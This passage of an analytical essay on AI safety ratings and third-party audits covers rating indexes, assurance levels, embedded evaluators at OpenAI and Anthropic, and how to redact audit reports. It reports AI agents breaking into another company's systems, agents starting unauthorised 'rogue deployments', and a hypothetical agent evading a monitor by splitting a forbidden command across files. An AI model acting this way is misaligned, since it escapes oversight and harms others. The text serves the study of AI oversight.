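- Weights account for only 6%.

They also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. The AI Safety Index could easily have the same problem, since a reviewer may grade one company in several domains in one sitting.

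The AI indexes differ in scope. The AI Safety Index covers military contracts and whistleblowers, while the Transparency Index has 34 indicators on the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Eight companies appear in both, and the table below ranks them against each other on each index. The last column shows their scores, out of a maximum of 1, on HELM Safety, a set of five Stanford tests of model behaviour. The institute gave its reviewers the HELM Safety results as evidence.

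| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, December 2025 | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 3rd | 0.97 |
| Google | 3rd | 2nd | 0.87 |
| Meta | 4th | 5th | No result |
| Alibaba | 5th | 6th | 0.98 |
| xAI | 6th | 8th | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 7th | 4th | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 8th | 7th | 0.67 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.79, or 0.71 for the seven companies that both indexes graded in December 2025. Both figures are higher than the average for environmental and social ratings, but with so few companies, swapping a couple of places would change them a lot. The indexes probably agree partly because both reward disclosure. DeepSeek's rank differs the most between the two, fairly clearly because it has no safety framework but lets anyone download its models, which tends to go with openness about how a developer built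 them.

Tests of models don't always match the indexes' grades for companies. Alibaba's model scored highest on HELM Safety, but the reviewers gave Alibaba a D-. Both results can be true, because a company can train a model to refuse harmful requests and still have no plan for a more dangerous model. Other tests fit the indexes better. Whitehead reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in Gray Swan's tests of cheating by AI agents.

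Even a mundane measurement problem can change how companies compare. The institute's evidence sheet gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a zero on the social bias test, one of five HELM tests. Google's average of 0.87 is correct only if it excludes that zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and put Google behind DeepSeek. The zero may well come from a test that failed to run properly, but someone had to decide whether to count it.

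If AI ratings behave like environmental ones, people who set up a scheme should spend less time on choosing weights and more on defining what counts as evidence. For example, one grader might count testing by any outside firm as "independent testing", while another might require that the firm take no money from the developer. The institute's latest survey begins to address this by asking about evaluators' financial ties.

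### Objections to the AI Safety Index

#### It rewards disclosure instead of safety

A company that publishes an impressive security policy and ignores it will get a better grade than one that protects its models from theft better than anyone else but publishes nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. It left spending on protecting models from theft out of its grading because companies rarely disclose it.

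The objection is correct, but it doesn't mean Larkfield deserves credit for precautions nobody can see. It would be a mistake, though, to read an F as proof of bad conduct. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F in Governance, where some reviewers found little to evaluate and others noted that no one had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A separate mark for "not enough evidence" would have described them better and still put pressure on them to publish something.

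#### It marks down companies that don't answer the survey

In July, the five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. Between December and July, Meta started answering and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh.

Nobody can say how much of this pattern the survey caused. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, the panel had changed slightly, and a company with good policies has more reason to reply. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. If a reviewer weights all ten equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them adds about 0.07 to the overall score, while xAI's score fell by 0.52. Missing answers can indirectly lower a score by more than 0.07, because they leave gaps in other domains. For example, xAI's grade for Governance fell from a D to an F, and 16 of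 the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, which counts in that domain.

#### It doesn't suit open models

Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the criteria suit closed models and penalise developers like itself, whose models customers can download and modify. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports Mistral's argument that businesses using such a model decide how to deploy it and can build the safety controls their situation requires. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral many times and it never answered the survey.

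Mistral's objection is valid for some indicators, since a developer can't watch for misuse on a customer's own computers, and users can strip out safeguards such as watermarks. But many other indicators have nothing to do with openness. Mistral promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, and it still hasn't published one. It could also publish a whistleblower policy without changing how it distributes its models. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release many open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

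Customers' ability to add controls also does little to reduce the worst risks, because an attacker won't add any. Careful testing before release is more important for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

#### The publisher and the reviewers have political views

The Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer, David Krueger, who calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement.

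The publisher should drop the indicator for whether a company's chief executive signed the publisher's own petition for a ban, because a company could have good safety practices and still think the ban is a bad idea. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's had signed, and Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by 0.01. Assuming equal weights, a single indicator can be worth up to 0.07, so the signature may have decided fifth place.

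A strict panel of reviewers seems to affect how bad the industry looks much more than how the companies rank. Existential Safety is the domain where a pessimistic panel would have the most influence. Averaging only the other five domains leaves every company in the same place, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might swap. The letter grades do change, and Anthropic would have a B-.

It's harder to rule out that all seven reviewers share an assumption that favours one company. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the panel mostly agreed or whether a C is the average of As and Fs. The institute could publish the spread of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers. Adding a few experts who doubt that AI threatens human survival would make the results more persuasive to people who aren't already worried.

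#### Chinese companies work under different rules

American developers make many voluntary safety commitments. Chinese companies pay more attention to binding rules, official standards and even drafts of future rules. An index that counts voluntary commitments will therefore tend to favour American companies. One such indicator is whether a company has reported its practices under a scheme run by the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that doesn't include China.

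The institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain and by including Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, among the seven reviewers. The objection is also weaker because, according to the summary, China has no binding national rule that specifically addresses frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. Chinese law therefore can't substitute for the safety frameworks that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek haven't published.

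The correction doesn't go far enough on other subjects. China requires companies to label AI-generated content and limits what they may do with users' data, and its AI and data laws carry fines of up to 5% of turnover. An American developer can withdraw a voluntary promise at any time, as the retreat from pause commitments showed. Yet the institute criticizes Z.ai because its rating largely reflects Chinese regulation instead of the company's own leadership on safety. If the grade is supposed to show customers how well a company manages risk, a safeguard should earn the same credit whether the company chose it or the law required it.

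## Auditing a developer from the inside

Public documents and questionnaires can't show whether Larkfield, the imaginary developer, does what it promises, because most of the evidence is in its logs and in what its employees know. An auditor examines that evidence from inside the company. Suppose Larkfield promises to test every model for dangerous abilities before its own employees start using it. That promise is worth checking because a model can do harm before a company sells it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

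### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process, so that readers can compare companies and a second auditor can check the first one's work. For Larkfield's promise, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Agree on the scope and criteria. The contract names the claim, the models, the period and the evidence that would count as a pass. Larkfield may steer the auditor towards its best-behaved product and away from research models with fewer safeguards. The sign of this is a conclusion narrower than the promise, such as one about "the released model" when Larkfield promised to test every model.
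2. Secure access. The auditor works at Larkfield's offices or on a company laptop, under a confidentiality agreement, and both sides name someone to settle disputes over access. Larkfield may stall, or refuse by citing trade secrets. A dated record of every request and answer makes this visible. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should hold an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.
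3. Gather evidence. The auditor reads documents, interviews employees, collects logs and tests models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless as none and that auditors mainly need access to people. The danger is that Larkfield picks both the documents and the people. Files that all date from the week before the audit are a warning sign, and so are interviewees who give the same answer in the same words.
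4. Test the claim against the evidence. The auditor compares the time of each model's first test with the time an employee first used it, and reruns some of the tests. The tested version may differ from the one in use, because Larkfield has since added a tool or switched off a filter. If the two versions answer the same questions very differently, the auditor should find out why.
5. Draft the findings. Each conclusion should point to the records behind it. A draft can easily claim too much, for instance by turning "we found no untested models in three weeks" into "there are none". A second auditor who can't reach the same conclusion from the same files has probably found such a mistake.
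6. Let the company correct facts. Larkfield might show that a model only seemed to be in use before its test because two logs used different time zones. It might also press for softer wording. If the auditor keeps every objection and reply on file, a reviewer can see which changes fixed an error and which only spared the company embarrassment.
7. Report. The report gives the scope, anything the auditor couldn't examine and why, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, how much confidence they deserve, and what the company should fix. Brundage and colleagues would give the board the full version and the public a summary. A summary can drop the auditor's reservations without the public noticing, so they want the auditor to confirm that it is fair.

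An assessor can also decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the list of past assessments in its *Scheming research*.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ran into several of these problems, although OpenAI cooperated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addresses seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the range of dates the investigation covered. The scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes, so the report does not assess whether OpenAI responded well.

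The team spent two days at OpenAI at the end of July and wrote a private report that raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI had them back for two more days and gave them a fuller set. On that third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in the agents' messages, was an agent's name and not a stage of some joint project, as they had thought.

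They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Each of the three would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day to finish them all during the visits. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

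OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team corrected it and changed its structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that some of their judgement calls were influenced by knowing that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. The sixth step has to guard against this pressure.

METR had described a much larger kind of investigation in July. According to The Decoder, outsiders would trace an agent's misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause, and the work could take weeks or months. The August team got further than anyone else outside OpenAI had, but it did not assess the fixes.

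### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week review and a three-year one can both end with "we found no serious problems". Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how sure the auditor is of such a conclusion, which depends mostly on access and time. The levels don't grade the company, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a developer is careless.

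| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can say | What a dishonest company could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with and without its filters; some internal documents; a few key staff | There are no glaring problems with this system | Nearly anything it leaves out of the documents |
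| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to models' inner workings; samples of logs, training data and computing records; staff in several departments | The company did what it claims in the areas examined | Models outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled forgery |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, all relevant staff and internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
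| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new tricks, or unknown flaws in trusted encryption |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the one for AAL-4 looks low, given that it must pay for several inspection teams and for taking chips apart to look for tampering. They intend AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, for more than company audits. They think the United States and China might one day need it to check that each is keeping an agreement on AI.

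For now they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They say the companies closest to the front should aim for AAL-2 soon. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if someone first invested heavily in the methods.

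METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks has been counted among the first audits at AAL-1, the bottom of the scale. METR's June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) illustrates the access involved at this level. METR could query the finished model and a version without guardrails, read the model's raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR warned that its main measurement depended heavily on choices it made in the analysis.

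### One promise at each level

Suppose Larkfield gives the auditor a list of 20 models and a test report for each. Larkfield promised to test every model before internal use, but it broke that promise with three models. Engineers used a model called Heron for five days before its test, and someone then backdated the report. Kestrel, a large model that Larkfield trained in secret, isn't on the list. Neither is Wren, a copy of a tested model that one team used little compute to retrain so that it refuses fewer requests.

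An AAL-1 auditor would probably find none of this. The audit covers one system, and even if that system were Heron, the auditor would see a report with an acceptable date. The auditor would honestly conclude that Larkfield's documents are consistent with its promise for the model under review.

At AAL-2, the auditor could compare Heron's report with the logs of when employees first used the model. The auditor would catch the false date if Heron was in the sample and nobody had altered the logs too. The auditor would find Kestrel only by luck, for example if an engineer mentioned it in an interview. That's a good reason to interview people Larkfield didn't suggest.

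An AAL-3 auditor should find Kestrel through computing records. If Larkfield's chips ran for 100 million hours and the models on the list account for only 80 million, Larkfield has to explain the rest. The auditor might still miss Wren, because retraining it took so little computing power. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level covers only training runs above an agreed size. A promise about every model is therefore very hard to verify. Larkfield could make verification easier by promising instead to test every model above a stated size and every retrained copy that more than a few people use.

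AAL-4 is meant to catch Wren too, even if Larkfield forged its records, because the auditor would have logs that nobody could secretly change. But proving that a test took place doesn't show that it was a good test, which depends on the standard.

### Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, which would come close to AAL-3. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would also get company computers and direct contact with employees. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff.

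The comparison makes the plan look slightly stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw its invitation. When Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator, it had not yet decided what evaluators could see or how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

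In November, METR published a separate review of Anthropic, which had let it see test scores for unreleased models and interview researchers. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Nobody could have established the speedup from public documents, but Anthropic's heavy redactions make the finding hard to check.

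### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limits |
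| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); perhaps later its monitoring | Samples of the model at different stages, of its training and test records, and of the alerts it set off | Reports to follow |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | Findings, except on models that only OpenAI uses |
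| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own software | Some lessons, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most ambitious part. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion while employees were using them, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see code, training results that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or trade-secret reasons, but not because it looks bad.

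ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord. That seems fair, because the accord calls for checking whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and Apollo's fourth claim bears directly on this.

However, they fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, notes in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who knew of something like Kestrel would then have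 to report it with OpenAI's knowledge, and many would keep quiet. Thezvi sees another reason for silence in OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It plans about eight weeks of follow-on work with Transluce in early 2027, which is a good sign because Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

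The more basic gap, as thezvi notes, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI had made Larkfield's promise, nobody in this programme would be responsible for checking whether it was true. The work goes deeper than AAL-1 in places, and Apollo's four months would fit AAL-2, though an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's wider practices. These evaluations of models and monitoring are unusually well informed, but OpenAI still needs someone to audit the company itself.

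### What developers want from outsiders

A year before these pledges, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described its members' approach in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether the evidence supports its conclusions. They can also test a safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

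Developers and would-be auditors agree on much about method. Both want assessors who have technical expertise and independent judgement, and both value replication. The Forum acknowledges that outsiders who repeat a test often find subtle faults, such as scoring errors or results that change with small differences in wording. A company that wanted only automatic approval would have little reason to mention this. Both sides also accept that some information is too sensitive to share freely.

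Brundage and colleagues differ from the Forum mainly over who decides what the assessor looks at. The Forum expects developers to choose when to bring in outsiders and how deep they go, and thinks a limited check may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. Its report doesn't cover broader auditing or legal compliance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the scope when they find something worrying, and judge the whole company, including models it never releases.

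The developers are right that a full audit of every minor model would waste the time of scarce experts. But Larkfield's own tests determine how far a model seems to be from a threshold. If those tests are faulty, Larkfield will order the lightest check for the model that most needs a thorough one. A reasonable compromise would let the developer propose the depth of each assessment and let the auditor pick a few supposedly harmless models at random for a full review.

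Anthropic has since moved closer to the auditors' position. Its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports.

### Too few auditors

The Forum says that few organisations can do this work, as do Brundage and colleagues. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. By that measure, even a narrow audit needs people who understand training, security, monitoring and management.

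Apollo is assigning six people for four months to four claims about one kind of misbehaviour at one company. Doing the same at all six companies that signed the accord, at the same time, would take 36 such specialists and would still leave out biological weapons, theft of models and how managers make decisions. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another simultaneously, which would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of specialists.

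Small teams can still do useful work. METR needed only one employee for three weeks to find the weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring. At OpenAI, one METR employee and a colleague from Redwood took the same time. But showing that no serious faults remain takes far more people and time than proving that one exists. When auditors are scarce, companies and governments should probably use them to look for faults, and only sparingly to certify developers as safe.

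Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. Large accounting or consulting firms could also hire small specialist groups as subcontractors, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the August investigation. It made mistakes there, which is a good reason for people to reread a random sample of the documents it summarises and to say in the report how often it was wrong.

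### How long a finding lasts

Models change while auditors are still writing their reviews. Anthropic issued a risk report in August 2026, and METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then it had published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A review like this still helps readers judge the company's methods, but its conclusions may not apply to the latest model.

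METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without permission, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months and planned to repeat the assessment late in the year. It also reported more direct access and more editorial freedom than in earlier assessments, so this kind of work can improve when companies agree to repeat it.

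How quickly a finding expires depends on what it is about. "Larkfield tested Heron five days late" will always be true. "Larkfield tests its models before internal use" describes a habit, and might reasonably remain valid for six months or a year unless the company reorganises its safety team or has a serious incident. "Heron cannot help someone break into a bank" could become false the day Larkfield connects Heron to a new tool or an outsider finds a better way to prompt it.

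Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should cancel a finding, so for now the contract could list the obvious triggers: a new model, a new tool, a weaker filter or a serious incident. Larkfield would have to tell the auditor about each one within a few days, and the published summary would mark the affected findings as out of date until the auditor rechecked them. The interval between audits should also shrink as development speeds up. If Anthropic is developing AI twice as fast as a year ago, an annual audit there has to cover about twice as much change.

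## Publishing findings while protecting secrets and personal data

An auditor who has spent months inside Larkfield, the imaginary developer, knows how it trains its models, where its safeguards fail, what some of its users typed and which managers ignored a warning. The auditor can't put all of this in a public report. But if Larkfield alone decides what to leave out, readers have little reason to trust what remains in the report.

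### Which secrets deserve protection

| What Larkfield wants to withhold | Is that reasonable? | What the assessor can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as a training method | Yes, if a rival could use the detail | The conclusion, and how far it depends on the secret |
| Details that would help an attacker | Yes, but often only until Larkfield fixes the flaw | That the flaw exists, how serious it is and how often the attack worked |
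| Personal data about users and staff | Yes | Counts and rates, invented examples of the same pattern, job roles instead of names |
| Embarrassing facts | No | All of them |

Most of the difficulty in judging requests to remove details comes from embarrassment, because a company seldom admits to it. Suppose Larkfield finished its biological-weapons test two weeks after employees began using the model. It might ask the auditor to remove both dates because, it says, they reveal its release schedule. One quick check is whether Larkfield would publish the same detail if it were flattering. If it has already boasted about finishing a test three weeks before a release, it can't reasonably call such dates a trade secret.

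In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives four reasons for cutting material from its public risk reports: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It adds that it may have other reasons. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed tighter rules for all large developers, under which they could redact only trade secrets, information that would materially compromise safety or security, and anything the law requires them to withhold. California has a similar rule for the documents it requires developers to publish.

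Details of an attack can usually be published after a delay. In software security, researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 would similarly give AI developers time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. This makes sense for a flaw in a filter, but there is no reason to delay a finding that Larkfield skipped a test, because attackers couldn't use it.

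Too much secrecy can also leave other people exposed, because companies that share a flaw can't fix it if the one that finds it keeps quiet. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic at first had users of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, sign confidentiality agreements that kept them from sharing what they found. Anthropic relaxed the agreements in May 2026.

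### Redactions that readers can judge

Suppose the auditor's private report says that an agent evaded Larkfield's monitor in 14 of 40 trials by splitting a forbidden command across three files. The public version could report the 14 evasions in 40 trials and note that the auditor is withholding the method until Larkfield fixes the flaw. Readers would still learn that the monitor failed about a third of the time. If the auditor cut the whole paragraph without saying so, readers might assume that the monitor had worked.

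Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in its risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each. When it commissions a full external review, the reviewers get a version with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. They say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of the redacted material matters to a point on which they disagree with the company. This arrangement is strong because the people who judge the redactions have read the redacted material.

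Its weakness is that Anthropic doesn't have to use it for every report. The policy requires a full review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judthe conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or the trust that helps govern it decides whether a report omits that much. Many employees can read the full version and object, but they would have to challenge their employer. The trust can also request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, but that review may be private.

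Anthropic's June proposal has a better criterion, which is that a reader of the public report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. An auditor could test this by asking three experts who have seen only the public version to estimate the risk. If they are much less worried than the auditor, the redactions have hidden too much. METR's November review of Anthropic, which is heavily redacted, would be a good report to start with.

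Larkfield can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file containing the full report. Changing a single letter of the report would change the code, so a regulator who opens the file two years later can tell whether anyone has edited it.

### Different versions for different readers

A tiered report gives officials more detail than it gives the public. Under Illinois's mandatory audits, the state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the audit reports, and developers publish a high-level summary, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would also have a government centre publish combined findings from all audits. Combining findings works better in a large industry, because with about half a dozen frontier developers,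 a statement that one of them had skipped a test would cast suspicion on all the others.

Officials who hold the full report must be able to keep it secret. Public-records laws let journalists and competitors request government documents, so Anthropic's proposal would exempt the incident reports that developers send to the government. Exempting audit reports seems reasonable too, as long as the public summary is required to at least give a conclusion on every promise the auditor checked, list what the auditor couldn't examine, and count the redactions by type. Otherwise a developer could meet the Illinois requirement with a few positive paragraphs.

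Some disputes will remain. An opinion article in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold when publication might enable harm. The public version would still record the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the fact that the two sides disagreed. Larkfield's contract would have to name the reviewer before the audit starts and set a deadline for its decision, perhaps ten working days. The assessor could publish everything else in the meantime, so Larkfield couldn't delay a whole report by contesting one paragraph.

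### Examining evidence without taking it away

An assessor who works on Larkfield's premises can read a sensitive file without taking a copy away. OpenAI plans to work this way, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. But the developer still chooses which files the assessor sees. The Frontier Model Forum thinks assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and should first show that they can protect it. Mother Jones reports that METR said in October that outsiders who test unreleased models would ideally see as much code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

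Much of this conflict goes away when the assessor needs only an answer, not the data itself. Suppose the assessor wants to know how often Larkfield's staff override a safety alert. The assessor writes a short program that counts the overrides, and Larkfield checks that it does nothing else. Larkfield's servers run the program on the logs, and the assessor receives only the total. Some chips can keep the data encrypted while processing it and prove which program they ran, so neither side has to trust the other about which program was used. The non-profit OpenMined makes free software for this kind of remote query.

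Even totals can reveal private information about one person. If 41 users in a sample mentioned suicide, and the total falls to 40 when the assessor leaves out one account, the assessor knows that this user mentioned suicide. Larkfield can refuse to release totals for nearly identical samples, or add a little random noise to each total. The assessor also can't confirm through remote queries that the logs are complete, and has to compare them with other records and talk to staff.

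### Reading 10,000 user conversations

Suppose Larkfield's chatbot is meant to give a helpline number to anyone who seems to be thinking about suicide. Larkfield says it does, and an assessor asks for 10,000 conversations to check.

Larkfield's software flagged 20,000 of last month's 10 million conversations as possibly being about suicide. By checking a random 1,000 of those, the assessor could estimate how often the chatbot gave the number, to within about three percentage points. But the conversations that the software failed to flag are more worrying. If the assessor checks a random 9,000 unflagged conversations and finds no missed cases, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 3,000 unflagged conversations should have been flagged. That could still mean more than 3,000 missed conversations a month, so asking for 10,000 conversations in total isn't excessive.

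The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, would require that kind of reasoning if the sample included European users. Its principle of data minimisation forbids using more personal data than is necessary for the purpose. The assessor needs the text, but not names, email addresses or payment details. The assessor's own software could screen the 9,000 unflagged conversations on Larkfield's servers, so that people read only the ones it picks out and a few hundred others chosen at random.

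Removing names doesn't make a conversation anonymous. A user might mention being a nurse at the only hospital in a small town and going through a divorce, and a neighbour could identify them from those details. Under a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, data with the names removed may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling could help the assessor, but not Larkfield, which can still match each conversation to an account.

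#### The legal basis

Under the GDPR, anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal bases. Consent is awkward here because users who agree may differ from those who don't. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an audit required by Illinois wouldn't qualify. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests". Larkfield would have to show that checking the safeguard is a real interest, that these data are necessary for the check, and that users' interests don't outweigh Larkfield's. It should also tell users in its privacy notice that outside assessors may read some conversations.

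The bigger obstacle is that many of these conversations reveal something about a person's health. The GDPR bans the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a batch contains sensitive and ordinary data that can't be separated, the ban applies to the whole batch. Larkfield would then need either users' explicit consent or an exception in EU or national law for research or important public interests.

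Without such a law, the safest plan in Europe would combine volunteers' conversations with invented ones that the assessor types into test accounts. This evidence would be weaker, because neither kind of conversation is typical of real users in distress. European legislators who want serious audits of this kind of safeguard should probably write an exception for such audits, with strict conditions.

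#### The contract

If the assessor handles the data on Larkfield's behalf, it is a "processor" under the GDPR and needs a contract that covers security, confidentiality, subcontractors and the deletion or return of the data. The contract must also say that the assessor acts only on Larkfield's documented instructions, which is odd for an independent auditor. An assessor that chooses its own questions and methods is probably a "controller", either jointly with Larkfield or separately, and would then need its own legal basis for processing the data. Being a controller involves more work but suits an independent auditor better.

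Larkfield may be only a processor of conversations from business accounts. If a hospital uses the chatbot, for example, the hospital decides what happens to its patients' data. The simplest solution is to leave business accounts out of the sample and say so in the report.

#### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and American companies usually don't need a legal basis for each use of data, but they do have to keep their promises. If Larkfield promises in its privacy policy that no outsider reads conversations, the Federal Trade Commission could treat sharing them as deception. California requires a contract that limits what a service provider does with personal information, and its rules for de-identified data ban attempts to re-identify anyone. Hospitals and their suppliers have to follow a separate federal law on health records. An older federal law restricts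 some communications services from handing over the content of messages without consent, but it isn't clear how far that applies to chatbots. For American users, Larkfield could solve most of these problems by updating its terms before the audit and asking for consent where the law is unclear.

Staff records also need care, because in a report on a small team, a job title such as "the biosecurity lead" may identify someone as surely as a name does. Describing the person as "a manager" is usually enough, unless the finding is about someone whose public role makes them accountable, such as the chief executive.

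### Who controls the wording

Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept that an outside assessor may publish bad news. They differ on how much influence the developer keeps over the report.

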